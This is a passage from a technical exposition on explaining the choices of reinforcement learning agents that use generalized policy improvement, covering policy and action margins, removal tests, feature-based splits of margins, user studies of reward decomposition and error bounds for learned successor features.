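| Weight on apples | Winner at the start | Agent does what the winner would do at the start | Agent follows the winner's own policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Policy 2 | Yes | Yes |
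| 0.14 to 0.375 | Policy 2 | Yes | No |
| 0.375 to 0.56 | Policy 1 | No | No |
| 0.56 to 0.67 | Policy 1 | No | Yes |
| Above 0.67 | Policy 1 | Yes | Yes |

In the top and bottom rows, the winner is already optimal for the new task, so the agent cannot do better by departing from it. With a weight of 0.3 on apples, the agent goes Right, as policy 2 would, but then takes path A, which policy 2 would not take, even though policy 2 is still the winner. With a weight of 0.6, the agent departs from policy 1 on its first move, then follows it exactly and earns the predicted 0.66.

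An engineer can't infer from a win that either claim holds. The imitation claim is easy to test when the agent acts, by calculating which action the winning policy would take. The forecast claim depends on comparisons the agent hasn't made yet, so testing it requires running or simulating the episode.

### Agents that commit to one policy

Other methods choose a stored policy and keep it for a whole task or episode. The imitation and forecast claims are closer to true for those methods.

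Barreto and colleagues explain that the 2008 method of Neville Mehta and others can choose one policy for a whole task because it scores each policy by its average reward, which does not depend on the current state. If the agent then runs the chosen policy unchanged, all three claims hold.

In the apple and berry problem, an agent that had to commit to one policy from the start would choose policy 2, which earns 0.55, over policy 1, which earns 0.50. Its actions would be simpler to explain, but it would earn 0.125 less than with GPI. The explanation would also name policy 2, whereas policy 1 wins the GPI comparison at the start. Policy 1's winning value of 0.65 depends on a first move that policy 1 would not make, so winning does not make it the better of the two policies for the task.

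Probabilistic policy reuse, the rival method in the four-room experiment, draws an old policy at random and keeps it for one episode, but follows it at each step only with probability $\eta$. On the steps where it follows the old policy, it takes that policy's own best action, so it imitates the policy by construction. Knowing which policy was drawn still gives only a weak forecast of the agent's actions over many steps. The experimenters tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for $\eta$, and even at 0.5 the chance of reusing the old policy ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

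The selection claim also doesn't hold under policy reuse. Policy reuse draws a policy at random, so it may not pick the one that has earned the most on the task. The odds of drawing each policy also depend on averages over past episodes, not on the agent's current state.

Agents that use options commit for a shorter time. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes an agent that explores a grid of four rooms mostly at random. On 5% of its decisions, it picks an option and follows its policy until the option terminates. This agent needed about 2,300 steps on average to visit every state, against about 27,000 for a purely random agent, so following an option to its end can itself be useful. The forecast claim holds here until the option terminates. But the agent picks the option by chance, so naming the option doesn't explain why the agent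 chose it.

### Writing the explanation

For a GPI agent, the following procedure keeps the wording to what the computation supports:

1. Check that GPI chose the action and that it was not a random exploratory step.
2. Name the action and the winner together, as one plan, with the predicted return and the feature totals behind it.
3. Calculate the winner's own action from its training weights and state whether the agent's action agrees with it.
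4. Name the other policies that support the action, and state in what sense they do.
5. Report how long the winner has held, and on how many of those steps the agent took the winner's own action.

For the first move in the example, this gives:

> The agent went Right because going Right and then following policy 1, which was trained to collect only apples, had the highest predicted return (0.65, from 0.7 apples and 0.6 berries). On their own, policy 1 would have gone Left and policy 2 would have gone Right. The agent will compare the policies again in the next room.

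In the right room, the explanation would be:

> The agent took path A because taking it and then following policy 2, which was trained to collect only berries, had the highest predicted return (0.675, from 0.5 apples and 0.85 berries). On its own, policy 2 would have taken path B, and policy 1 would have taken path A. Policy 2 has just replaced policy 1 as the winning policy.

An explanation of the last step is better without the policies. The agent took the berries because they were worth 0.125 and the apples were worth 0.1. A sentence about either policy would only reflect how the program breaks ties between them.

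Step 3 needs little extra computation because the four-room agent already computes the winner's own next action from the stored training weights when it updates the winner's successor features. If the winner is the unfinished policy for the current task, its training weights are the current task weights, so the agent's action automatically matches the winner's own. This match is uninformative, and the explanation should state that the winner is the policy still in training.

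Step 3 needs a different calculation when the base policies are themselves GPI policies. Barreto and colleagues also trained a simulated two-joint robot arm on four target positions, and each of its four base policies was a GPI policy for one target. To find what one of these policies would do, the engineer has to compare the predictions of all four networks under the weights for that policy's target, because using only the network with the policy's number could give the wrong action.

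In step 4, a policy can support an action in two ways. It may take that action on its own, or its highest candidate value under the new task weights may be for that action. At the start of the example, policy 2 supports Right in both ways. They conflict for policy 1, because its own action is Left but its highest candidate value is for Right. If several policies support the chosen action, removing the winner might not change what the agent does, so the explanation should not imply that the action depended on the winner alone.

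### Plotting the winner over an episode

A plot of the winning policy at each step might still be a useful summary of an episode, even if a single win doesn't support a forecast. Its usefulness depends on how long each policy keeps winning and how often the agent's actions match the winner's own. If policy 5 wins for forty steps in a row and the agent takes that policy's own action on thirty-eight of them, "the agent followed policy 5 for forty steps" is a good description of what happened, and it doesn't rely on the forecast claim.

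Long runs with matching actions occur when each base policy collects one feature and avoids the rest, as in the sets that Alver and Precup build. Suppose red and green items are both worth collecting. The new task weights only rescale the red policy's value, so its best action doesn't change, and the agent takes that action whenever the red policy wins. Until the agent picks something up, each step along the red policy's route multiplies that policy's value by $1/\gamma$. The same step can't raise the green policy's value by a larger factor, because it brings the agent at most one step closer to the green items. So once the red policy wins, it keeps winning until the agent reaches an item.

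This argument assumes exact values and no randomness. It can also fail next to a green item, where the agent may collect that item first and rely on the red policy for the rest. The argument also requires suitable features. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019), by Christopher Grimm and others, also builds on policies that each obtain one feature, but Alver and Precup say it requires features of a very specific form.

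A plot of winners can mislead even when it looks tidy. For the agent that has only policy 1, the plot would show policy 1 winning at all three steps, yet the agent takes policy 1's own action at only one of them. The agent with both policies first makes the berry policy's move and then the apple policy's. Its plot could suggest the reverse order, because it would show policy 1 (apples) winning first, then policy 2 (berries), then a tie. Rapid switching between winners can also suggest changes in behaviour that don't occur, because near-duplicate policies may alternate as winners.

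Papers on GPI mostly plot returns, but the commute maps in the 2020 article show the winning policy changing between home and the first café. At both points the agent makes the same next move as the winning policy would, so it does imitate the winner, and only the forecast that it will keep following that policy fails. This is a teaching example, though, and its authors chose the routes to make the idea clear. A similar map for an agent with an option keyboard would need more careful reading, because a long run of wins for one policy shows only that it kept winning under the controller's weights.

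The paper that introduced GPI includes maps of what the four-room agent had learned 200 steps into three randomly selected tasks. They plot functions the agent computes, such as its estimates of reward and value, but not which policy supplies the highest value at each point. An engineer could colour the same maps by winning policy, since the agent already calculates which one wins. Each map would apply to only one arrangement of objects. With 12 objects, each either present or collected, there are 4,096 arrangements, and the winners across the whole map may change whenever the agent picks one up.

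For a single episode, a plot over time is easier to read than a set of maps. One row should show the winner, with near-duplicates grouped, and a second should mark the steps where the agent took the winner's own action. A third row can show the gain $V_t - U_t$, which reveals changes of plan without a change of winner.

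## Measuring the margins between candidates

A plot of which policy wins the GPI comparison doesn't show whether it won easily or narrowly. An engineer can use the candidate values, which the agent has already calculated, to measure the winning policy's lead over the other policies and the chosen action's lead over the other actions.

### The policy margin and the action margin

Let $q_i(a)$ stand for the candidate value $\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$, $c$ for the winning policy and $a^*$ for the action the agent takes. The policy margin is the winning policy's best candidate value minus the best candidate value of any other base policy:

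$$\text{policy margin} = q_c(a^*) - \max_{i \neq c} \max_a q_i(a)$$

The action margin is the chosen action's highest candidate value minus the highest candidate value of any other action:

$$\text{action margin} = q_c(a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} \max_i q_i(a)$$

At the start of the apple and berry problem, with weights of (0.5, 0.5), the highest candidate value is 0.65, which comes from policy 1 taking Right. Policy 2's highest candidate value is 0.55, so the policy margin is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. The highest candidate value for Left is 0.50, so the action margin is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

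Each margin is a drop in predicted return. The agent's best prediction would fall by 0.10 without policy 1, and by 0.15 if something blocked the way to the right room. We can therefore use the policy margin to judge whether an explanation should single out policy 1, and the action margin to judge whether going Right was a close decision. The two margins can be very different with other task weights.

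| Task weights (apples, berries) | Winning policy | Action | Policy margin | Action margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Policy 1 | Right | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | Policy 1 | Right | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | Policy 1 | Tie | 0.23 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | Tie | Left | 0 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | Policy 1 | Right | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At (0.6, 0.4), policy 1 is well ahead of policy 2, but its predicted values for Left (0.60) and Right (0.66) are close. An explanation that reported only the margin between policies would hide how close the choice between actions was.

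The smaller of the two margins equals the gap between the best and second-best policy-action pairs, because every other pair differs from the best one in policy, action or both. A program should log both margins, because this gap alone doesn't show which margin was smaller.

A positive action margin doesn't prove that the chosen action is better, because candidate values leave out what the agent can gain by switching policies later. At (0.5, 0.5), the agent would earn 0.675 after Right and 0.50 after Left, so the real difference is 0.175, not 0.15. In a larger problem, the agent might gain so much by switching policies after the rejected action that that action would have been the better choice.

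### Removing the winning policy

Even a large policy margin doesn't mean the agent needed the winner to choose its action. We can test this directly by deleting the winner, recomputing the choice from the remaining policies and seeing whether the action changes. Without policy 1, the highest predictions are 0.50 for Left and 0.55 for Right, both from policy 2, so the agent still goes Right. The selection claim is correct because policy 1 supplied the highest prediction, but the agent didn't need policy 1 to choose Right.

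The test requires no new predictions. For the four-room agent on its last task, it excludes 4 of the 1,000 candidate values and finds the highest of the rest.

If the policy margin is smaller than the action margin, deleting the winning policy can't change what the agent does. Some other policy then has a candidate value higher than any value for the other actions, so that value must belong to the chosen action. This is the case at (0.5, 0.5), where the policy margin is 0.10 and the action margin is 0.15. If the policy margin is larger, the engineer has to delete the winner and check. At (0.6, 0.4), the policy margin is three times the action margin, yet the agent still goes Right without policy 1, because policy 2's predicted values are 0.48 for Right and 0.46 for Left.

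In the right room, removing the winning policy can change the action. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), policy 2 wins there and the agent takes path A, but without policy 2 it would take path B. An explanation can therefore include the stronger claim that the agent took path A because it had policy 2.

The test can also mislead when several policies support the same action. If the engineer deletes policy 1 for the whole episode at (0.5, 0.5), the agent still goes Right, takes path A and then the berries, and earns 0.675, as it does with both policies. Deleting only policy 2 gives the same result, so each policy looks dispensable even though the agent needs at least one of them. When deleting the winner changes nothing, the engineer should also delete the next winner, and continue until the action changes or no policies are left. The engineer should delete near-duplicate policies together, because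 if only one is deleted, the other wins in its place.

In this example, removing policy 1 lowers the agent's predicted return at the start by 0.10 but does not change its actual return. The policy margin therefore also does not measure lost reward.

For some agents, deleting one policy changes the others. In the robot-arm experiment by Barreto and colleagues, each base policy chooses its actions by searching all four networks. Deleting one network would therefore change the other three policies, and the remaining networks' successor features would no longer be accurate. An engineer can still leave that network out of a single comparison, but the result applies only to that comparison.

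### Ties

With weights of (−1, −1), the agent should collect as little as possible. After Left, policy 1 would collect (1.0, 0) and policy 2 would collect (0.3, 0.7), so both have a candidate value of −1.0. After Right, the values are −1.3 and −1.1. The action margin is 0.10, but the policy margin is zero, so the explanation should name both policies or neither. One that names neither is "The agent went Left because it would collect a total of 1.0 there under either policy, and at least 1.1 after Right."

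The opposite case occurs when apples are worth exactly twice as much as berries. Policy 1 wins clearly, with a policy margin of 0.23, but its predicted returns for Left and Right are equal. The explanation can identify the winning policy but not a reason for the action, because the agent used a tie-breaking rule to choose it.

When the agent learns its values, a program needs a threshold below which it treats a margin as a tie. The right threshold depends on how accurate the values are.

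### Comparing margins across tasks

Doubling the task weights doubles every candidate value and both margins, as the first and last rows of the table show, but the agent behaves as before. A margin of 0.30 on one task may therefore be no more decisive than a margin of 0.15 on another. Dividing each margin by the length of $w$ removes the effect of scaling the weights. The length of (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71, which gives scaled margins of 0.14 and 0.21, and the weights (1, 1) give the same scaled margins.

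Reporting a margin as a percentage of the winning value is unreliable, because that value can be zero or negative and changes when a designer adds a constant to every reward. Barreto and colleagues added such a constant with the robot arm, using 1 minus the distance to the target as the reward. Minus the distance would have expressed the same goal, but positive rewards help keep the estimates of untrained networks from dominating the maximum. With a discount factor of 0.9, the added 1 raises every candidate value by 10. The margins stay the same, but they would be quite different as percentages of the winning value.

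Discounting also makes margins vary within a task. Suppose the agent must choose between an object worth 1 and an object worth 0.8, equally far away in opposite directions. When both are next to the agent, the margin is 0.2. When both are twenty steps away, it is only about 0.07, although the preference is the same.

An engineer can correct for all of these effects by dividing each margin by the spread of the candidate values in the current state, which is the highest value minus the lowest. At (0.5, 0.5) the spread is 0.15, so the scaled policy margin is 2/3 and the scaled action margin is 1. But one very bad policy can inflate the spread, so scaled margins are comparable only between agents with the same base policies.

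Action margins also tend to be small where the agent can undo a move. In the four rooms, a step in the wrong direction and back wastes two steps, which at $\gamma = 0.95$ reduces the value of what lies ahead by about 10%, so the margin can be that small even when the decision is clear.

### Switching GPI off

The removal test deletes one policy from one decision. When Barreto and colleagues switched GPI off, they removed all the older policies from every decision on every task, which by the last task excluded 249 of the 250 policies. Without the older policies, the agent lost its lasting lead over probabilistic policy reuse.

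The agent without GPI still benefited from earlier learning, because it began each task with a copy of the previous task's successor features. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a weaker form of transfer. The experiment therefore compares an agent that can choose among many old policies with one that starts from a single old policy and modifies it.

Turning GPI off also changed what the agent learned, because old policies no longer won and the agent stopped refining their successor features. A later line of the pseudocode uses all the stored policies to pick the next action when it updates the current policy's successor features. If the researchers changed only the line that selects the winner, the old policies still influenced learning, and the experiment may understate how much they contribute.

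The result is good evidence that the set of old policies increases the agent's return, but it isn't evidence that any particular winner mattered on any particular step. The agent could do just as well without policy 137, because it stores so many near-duplicates. Testing individual policies would require deleting them one at a time, or in groups of near-duplicates, and measuring the return each time.

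### Splitting a margin by feature

A margin gives the size of a lead but no reason for it. Because a candidate value is a sum over features, the difference between two candidate values is also a sum over features. If the winner $c$ with action $a^*$ is compared to a rival policy $r$ with action $b$,

$$q_c(a^*) - q_r(b) = \sum_j w_j \left[\psi_j^{\pi_c}(s,a^*) - \psi_j^{\pi_r}(s,b)\right]$$

Each term is a feature's weight times the difference in how much of that feature the two plans would collect. At the start of the example, policy 1 with Right would collect (0.7, 0.6), and the runner-up, policy 2 with Right, would collect (0.2, 0.9). Policy 1 would therefore collect 0.5 more apples and 0.3 fewer berries. With both weights at 0.5, apples add 0.25 to the policy margin and berries subtract 0.15, giving a margin of 0.10.

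The action margin is harder to split because both policies give Left its best candidate value, 0.50, but reach it in different ways.

| Policy 1 with Right, compared with | Apples | Berries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 2 with Right | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Policy 1 with Left | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Policy 2 with Left | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

Compared with policy 1's plan for Left, the agent went Right for the berries and gave up some apples, but compared with policy 2's plan for Left, it went Right for the apples and gave up a few berries. Both explanations are correct, and both splits add up to the margin of 0.15. An explanation that splits a margin must therefore name the rival plan, and it should give both splits when two rivals are tied or nearly tied.

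The split also helps distinguish near-duplicates from policies that tie by coincidence. Between near-duplicates, the contribution of every feature is close to zero. At (−1, −1), however, policy 1 would collect 0.7 more apples and 0.7 fewer berries than policy 2 after Left. The contributions, −0.7 and +0.7, cancel out, so the policies have the same value even though they are different plans.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

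With two features, a person can take in the whole split at a glance, but some agents have dozens. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed a way to shorten such lists. Their method divides the reward into types that people can understand and compares two actions by how much of each type the agent expects. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that is enough to outweigh all the disadvantages. The following steps find one:

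1. Calculate the contribution of each feature to the difference between the preferred option and its rival.
2. Add up the sizes of all the negative contributions.
3. Sort the positive contributions from largest to smallest.
4. Take positive contributions from the top of the list until their sum exceeds the total from step 2, and report the features they belong to.

Suppose a policy margin of 0.10 in the four rooms splits into +0.12 for class 1 objects, −0.15 for class 2, +0.08 for class 3 and +0.05 for the goal. Class 1 alone doesn't outweigh the 0.15 disadvantage from class 2, but classes 1 and 3 together give 0.20, so the explanation includes these two and leaves out the goal.

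In the apple and berry problem, the 0.25 advantage in apples outweighs the 0.15 disadvantage in berries, so the minimal sufficient explanation for the policy margin is "more apples". For the action margin, it is "more berries" against policy 1's plan for Left and "more apples" against policy 2's plan. The choice of rival matters even more when the explanation is shortened, because the reader no longer sees the disadvantage that would have served as a warning.

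A minimal sufficient explanation also does not show how close the comparison was. The apples would be the whole explanation whether they contributed 0.25 or 0.151, so the engineer should report the margin too. The method is hardly needed when each policy in the set collects one feature and avoids the rest, because if the winner and the runner-up both have positive values, the only positive contribution comes from the winner's own feature.

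### Embedded self-predictions

A list of feature differences explains a choice only if the agent really used those features to choose. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, designed an agent for which this is guaranteed. It has two neural networks in sequence. The first predicts the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes an action and then follows its own policy. The second, a combining function $C$, turns these totals into an action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value:

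$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = C\big(\psi^{\hat{\pi}}(s,a)\big)$$

The predicted totals are successor features of the agent's own current policy $\hat{\pi}$, so the design is circular: the policy and the predictions depend on each other. The training algorithm is a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method for learning action values with a neural network. It trains the combining function on rewards and the first network on features, using slowly updated copies of both networks to compute the training targets. Lin and colleagues prove that the policy of a version that stores its values in tables converges to an optimal one if the features are expressive enough and the copies change rarely enough.

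To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, they need the contribution of each feature to the difference in value. Since $C$ can be non-linear, there is no fixed weight to multiply by. They use integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of $C$ for each feature along a straight line from the totals of $b$, written $x_b$, to the totals of $a$, written $x_a$:

$$\theta_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_j}\big(x_b + \alpha\,(x_a - x_b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

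Multiplying each $\theta_j$ by the difference in that feature's total gives contributions that add up exactly to $\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b)$. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound. If $C$ is linear, $\theta$ is the vector of weights and the method reduces to the feature split above. GPI compares exactly these sums, so the split of a GPI margin is also sound.

Lin and colleagues tested the agent on landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart, and Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built in StarCraft 2. They averaged each result over ten training runs. In the first two environments, the agent performed as well as ordinary DQN agents by the end of training. In Tug of War, with 17 features, it won nearly 100% of its games against the opponent it trained on. An agent with the same architecture that never trained on the features consistently failed to learn,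 probably because all its information had to pass through 17 numbers. With 131 features, that agent did learn, but more slowly.

They also compared the predicted feature totals with the totals from simulated episodes. The errors were small by the end of training in all three environments. This check is separate from soundness, which guarantees only that the contributions add up to the agent's preference, no matter how wrong its predictions are.

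Some of the example explanations matched common sense. When the spacecraft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, the agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, and a better chance of a good landing was enough on its own to explain this. Others revealed faults in the agent. When the cart was close to the right edge of the track, the agent pushed left because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation, it pushed left again, towards the left edge, and the explanation was the angle of the pole. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there.

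In a game of Tug of War against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had enough money to defend its bottom base but added only one building there, and lost. The split showed that the agent correctly predicted that a larger purchase would protect the base, but gave more weight to damage it expected to inflict later in the top lane. It had never lost this way during training. The researchers interpreted these case studies themselves, so the results show what an expert can find with such explanations, not how well other people would understand them.

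### Comparing policies as well as actions

The feature split and the minimal sufficient explanation apply to GPI with the same arithmetic. Juozapaitis et al. and Lin et al. compare two actions of an agent with one policy, but in GPI the rival plan can differ from the winning plan in its action, its policy or both. When both differ, there is no unique way to divide the credit between the action and the policy.

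In the last row of the table of splits, for example, policy 2 with Left has a value of 0.50 and policy 1 with Right has 0.65, a lead of 0.15. Changing the action first, from Left to Right under policy 2, adds 0.05, and then changing the policy adds 0.10. In the other order, changing the policy adds nothing, because both policies have 0.50 for Left, and changing the action adds 0.15. An explanation that credits policy 1 with two thirds of the lead is therefore no more correct than one that gives it no credit.

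An explanation is clearer when it varies only the action or only the policy. To explain the action, the engineer can keep the winning policy fixed and compare actions, as in "under policy 1, Right gives up 0.3 apples for 0.6 berries". To explain the choice of policy, the engineer can keep the action fixed and compare policies, as in "after Right, policy 1 would collect 0.5 more apples and 0.3 fewer berries than policy 2". These differences may not equal the two margins, because the runner-up policy may do best with another action and the best alternative action may have its highest value under another policy. Both explanations should therefore include the actual margins.

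Embedded self-predictions can also serve as forecasts because they concern the policy that the agent will go on to follow, whereas the predictions in GPI concern a base policy that the agent may abandon at the next step. The four-room agent does learn something closer to a self-prediction. On each new task, it trains the current policy's successor features on the actions that GPI would take next, so with enough experience they should approach what the agent itself will collect. An engineer could use them to compare actions and keep the base policies for explaining the winner. These successor features would be unreliable early in a task, when GPI relies most on the older policies.

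Both approaches need features that people can understand. Lin and colleagues argue that designing them is worth the effort where explanations matter, and that many applications already have suitable ones. Their combining function can learn a non-linear relation between features and value, whereas GPI with successor features is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of its features.

### User studies

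Researchers often don't test whether people understand an agent better after seeing such numbers. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that only 55 of 238 papers on explanation methods included a user study. In the same survey, eight of the ten works that explain single actions by expected reward use reward decomposition, which shows a separate predicted value for each type of reward. For a GPI agent, the equivalent is a bar of height $w_j \psi_j$ for each feature, so studies of reward decomposition are the most relevant evidence available.

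In an early study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 participants into four groups and measured how well each group understood an agent in a simple strategy game. The explanations were reward bars and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the agent. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanation.

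In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) compared reward bars with short videos. Each video shows a car on a motorway taking the agent's chosen action, next to what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then continued as usual. The researchers trained three agents that valued speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane differently. Participants saw four scenes for each agent and judged which of two types of reward mattered more to it.

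| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination of videos and bars did significantly better than either alone. Each person saw one type of explanation in the first study and all three in the second. Amitai and colleagues describe the videos and the bars as better than random, but guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so neither helped much alone unless the questionnaire offered other answers.

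Some of the improvement may have come from comparing two sets of reward bars rather than from the videos. People who saw only reward bars saw them just for the chosen action, whereas people who saw both bars and videos had bars for the chosen action and the alternative. This is a reason to show a GPI agent's winning policy's feature totals next to the runner-up's.

Participants' preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, although the combination produced the most correct answers. Satisfaction and confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the explanations in either study.

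Amitai and colleagues also considered choosing scenes by the gap in value between the best action and another action, which for an agent with a single policy is an action margin. This didn't work for their videos because, in the scenes with large gaps, the agents quickly returned to their original course after one different action, so the two halves of the video looked almost the same. A large action margin therefore doesn't reliably mean that an observer will see a difference.

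More recent studies test other kinds of explanation. *xSRL* (2024) reports a study with 270 participants, 30 in each of nine conditions, that tested explanations including one predicted value for the task and another for risk. Participants first received a lay introduction to these values, and people would probably need one to interpret margins too. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 70 participants, 37 of whom received explanations of an agent's failures in a modified version of the game Crafter. Those explanations come from a model of how the environment works rather than from predicted returns.

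None of these studies tested explanations that name a winning policy, and Saulières's section on explaining single actions, which covers work up to 2024, lists no such method. A suitable test would give one group the winner's name, another the feature totals of the winner and the runner-up, and a third no explanation. Participants would then predict the agent's next action and whether it would have acted differently without the winning policy. The removal test gives a definite answer to the second question, so participants' predictions would show whether naming a winner leads people to overestimate how much the agent depended on that policy.

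## Checking the explanation when successor features are approximate

The margins in the apple and berry problem come from exact successor features, which a learning agent never has. The four-room agent learns its successor features and task weights from experience, and both contain errors. An explanation can therefore correctly name the policy that won under the agent's estimates even when another policy has a higher true value.

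The explanation is faithful to the computation if it correctly describes how the agent chose the action. Learning errors don't affect this, because the agent did compare its learned candidate values and act on the highest one. The explanation is true of the environment if its predicted returns match the returns the policies would actually produce.

Suppose the agent in the apple and berry problem has learned a value of 0.59 for going Right and then following policy 1, when the true value is 0.65. For going Right and then following policy 2, the learned value is 0.61 and the true value is 0.55. The explanation "The agent went Right because policy 2 had the highest predicted return" is faithful, but "The agent went Right because following policy 2 from there would earn the most" is false, since policy 1 would earn 0.10 more.

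An engineer can use a log alone to show that the explanation is faithful, provided the program records the winning policy when it makes the decision. The four-room agent changes some of its successor features after every step, so recomputing the winner later may give a different policy. To show that the explanation is true of the environment, the engineer also needs to know how wrong the predictions can be.

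### The 2ε test

Let $\tilde q_i(a)$ be the learned candidate value of taking action $a$ and then following policy $i$, and let $q_i(a)$ be the true one. Suppose that every learned value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If policy $c$ wins with action $a^*$, then for every other policy $i$ and every action $a$

$$q_c(a^*) - q_i(a) \;\geq\; \big[\tilde q_c(a^*) - \varepsilon\big] - \big[\tilde q_i(a) + \varepsilon\big] \;\geq\; \text{policy margin} - 2\varepsilon$$

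If the policy margin, the winner's lead over the best other policy, exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is positive, so the named winner is truly the best. Likewise, if the action margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the chosen action truly has the highest candidate value, by the same argument with "every other action" in place of "every other policy".

Suppose the agent has learned the four candidate values at the start of the example (0.50, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.55), each within 0.06 of the truth, so the threshold is 0.12. The action margin of 0.15 exceeds the threshold, so the test certifies the action. Right is worth at least 0.59 and Left at most 0.56. The policy margin of 0.10 falls short, so the test doesn't certify the winning policy. After Right, policy 1 could be worth 0.59 and policy 2 could be worth 0.61.

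Failing the test doesn't show that the winner is wrong, because its value would have to be too high and a competing value too low, both by nearly the full $\varepsilon$. Passing the test also has limited meaning, because a certified action margin leaves out what the agent can gain by switching policies later.

The test becomes less strict if the engineer knows the accuracy of each policy's values separately. The winner's lead over policy $i$ then only has to exceed $\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_i$. If policy 1's values are within 0.02 and policy 2's are within 0.06, the threshold is 0.08, so the policy margin of 0.10 passes. A policy whose values are badly learned can prevent certification even if it never wins, because its true value might be much higher than predicted.

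### Errors in the successor features and in the task weights

A learned candidate value is $\tilde\psi \cdot \tilde w$, and its error has two parts:

$$\tilde\psi \cdot \tilde w - \psi \cdot w = (\tilde\psi - \psi)\cdot \tilde w + \psi \cdot (\tilde w - w)$$

The first part arises when the agent mispredicts what a policy would collect, and the second when it misjudges what those things are worth. This assumes that some set of weights fits the task. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) shows that the first part is at most the length of the weight vector times the size of the error in $\psi$. Doubling the weights doubles both this limit and the margins, so rescaling a task doesn't make its winners easier to certify.

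The robot-arm agent had no errors of the second kind, because the experimenters gave it the weights. The four-room agent draws small random weights at the start of each task and corrects them whenever a reward differs from its prediction. A correction changes only the weights of features that are active at that step, so the weight for class 2 stays at its random starting value until the agent touches an object of that class. At 0.1, the highest learning rate that Barreto and colleagues tried, each pickup removes a tenth of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about seven pickups. They report that the agent approximated the rewards well after 200 steps. An explanation of an earlier step should list the weights the agent had not yet learned.

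Errors in two candidate values partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. With $e = \tilde\psi - \psi$ for the error in the successor features, the error in the winner's lead over a rival $r$ is

$$(e_c - e_r)\cdot \tilde w + (\psi_c - \psi_r)\cdot(\tilde w - w)$$

If both candidates have the same error in $\psi$, it cancels out of this expression. An error in $w$ matters only for features that the two plans collect in different amounts.

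For example, suppose the agent estimates both weights as 0.55 when they are really 0.50. Its value for Right under policy 1 is then 0.065 too high, because that plan collects 1.3 items in total. Its value for Right under policy 2 is 0.055 too high, so the margin between them is wrong by only 0.01. An engineer who knew only that the values were wrong by up to 0.065 would set a threshold of 0.13. The learned policy margin of 0.11 would fall below that threshold, even though overestimating both weights by the same percentage can't change the winner.

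An error cancels out of a margin when both candidates being compared share it equally. If the agent predicts 0.1 too many apples after Right under both policies, the policy margin is still correct, but the action margin is 0.05 too large because the values for Left are unaffected.

The four-room agent's policies probably share many errors, since the agent starts each new policy's successor features as a copy of the previous policy's. The robot-arm agent has a separate network for each policy, so its errors are less likely to cancel between policies. If an engineer can measure the error in a margin directly, the margin only has to exceed that error, not $2\varepsilon$.

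### Why the guarantee on return does not cover the winner

Theorem 1, which guarantees that GPI does almost as well as every base policy, also assumes that the learned values are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. But it bounds the loss in return and does not establish that the agent identified the right winner. The proof first shows that the maximum of the learned values over the base policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the true maximum. The rest of the proof uses only that maximum, regardless of which policy attains it.

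An agent can therefore name the wrong winner and lose little or no return, for example when it stores near-duplicate policies. It can also name the right winner when the theorem guarantees almost nothing about its return. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the theorem's bound on the loss is 2.4, more than twice the reward for reaching the goal in the four rooms, but the agent still names the right winner on any step where the policy margin is above 0.12.

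The proof gives a lower bound that an explanation can use. With learned values, the agent still earns on average at least the winning value minus $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the deduction is $39\varepsilon$, so it is risky to claim that the agent will earn at least the predicted return, even when the predictions are fairly accurate.

Later bounds also concern return. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss by a sum that includes the largest error in any stored policy's successor features. For agents that act on the successor features of a single policy chosen to suit the task, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss by the product of $3/(1-\gamma)$, the size of the task weights, and the largest error in $\psi$.

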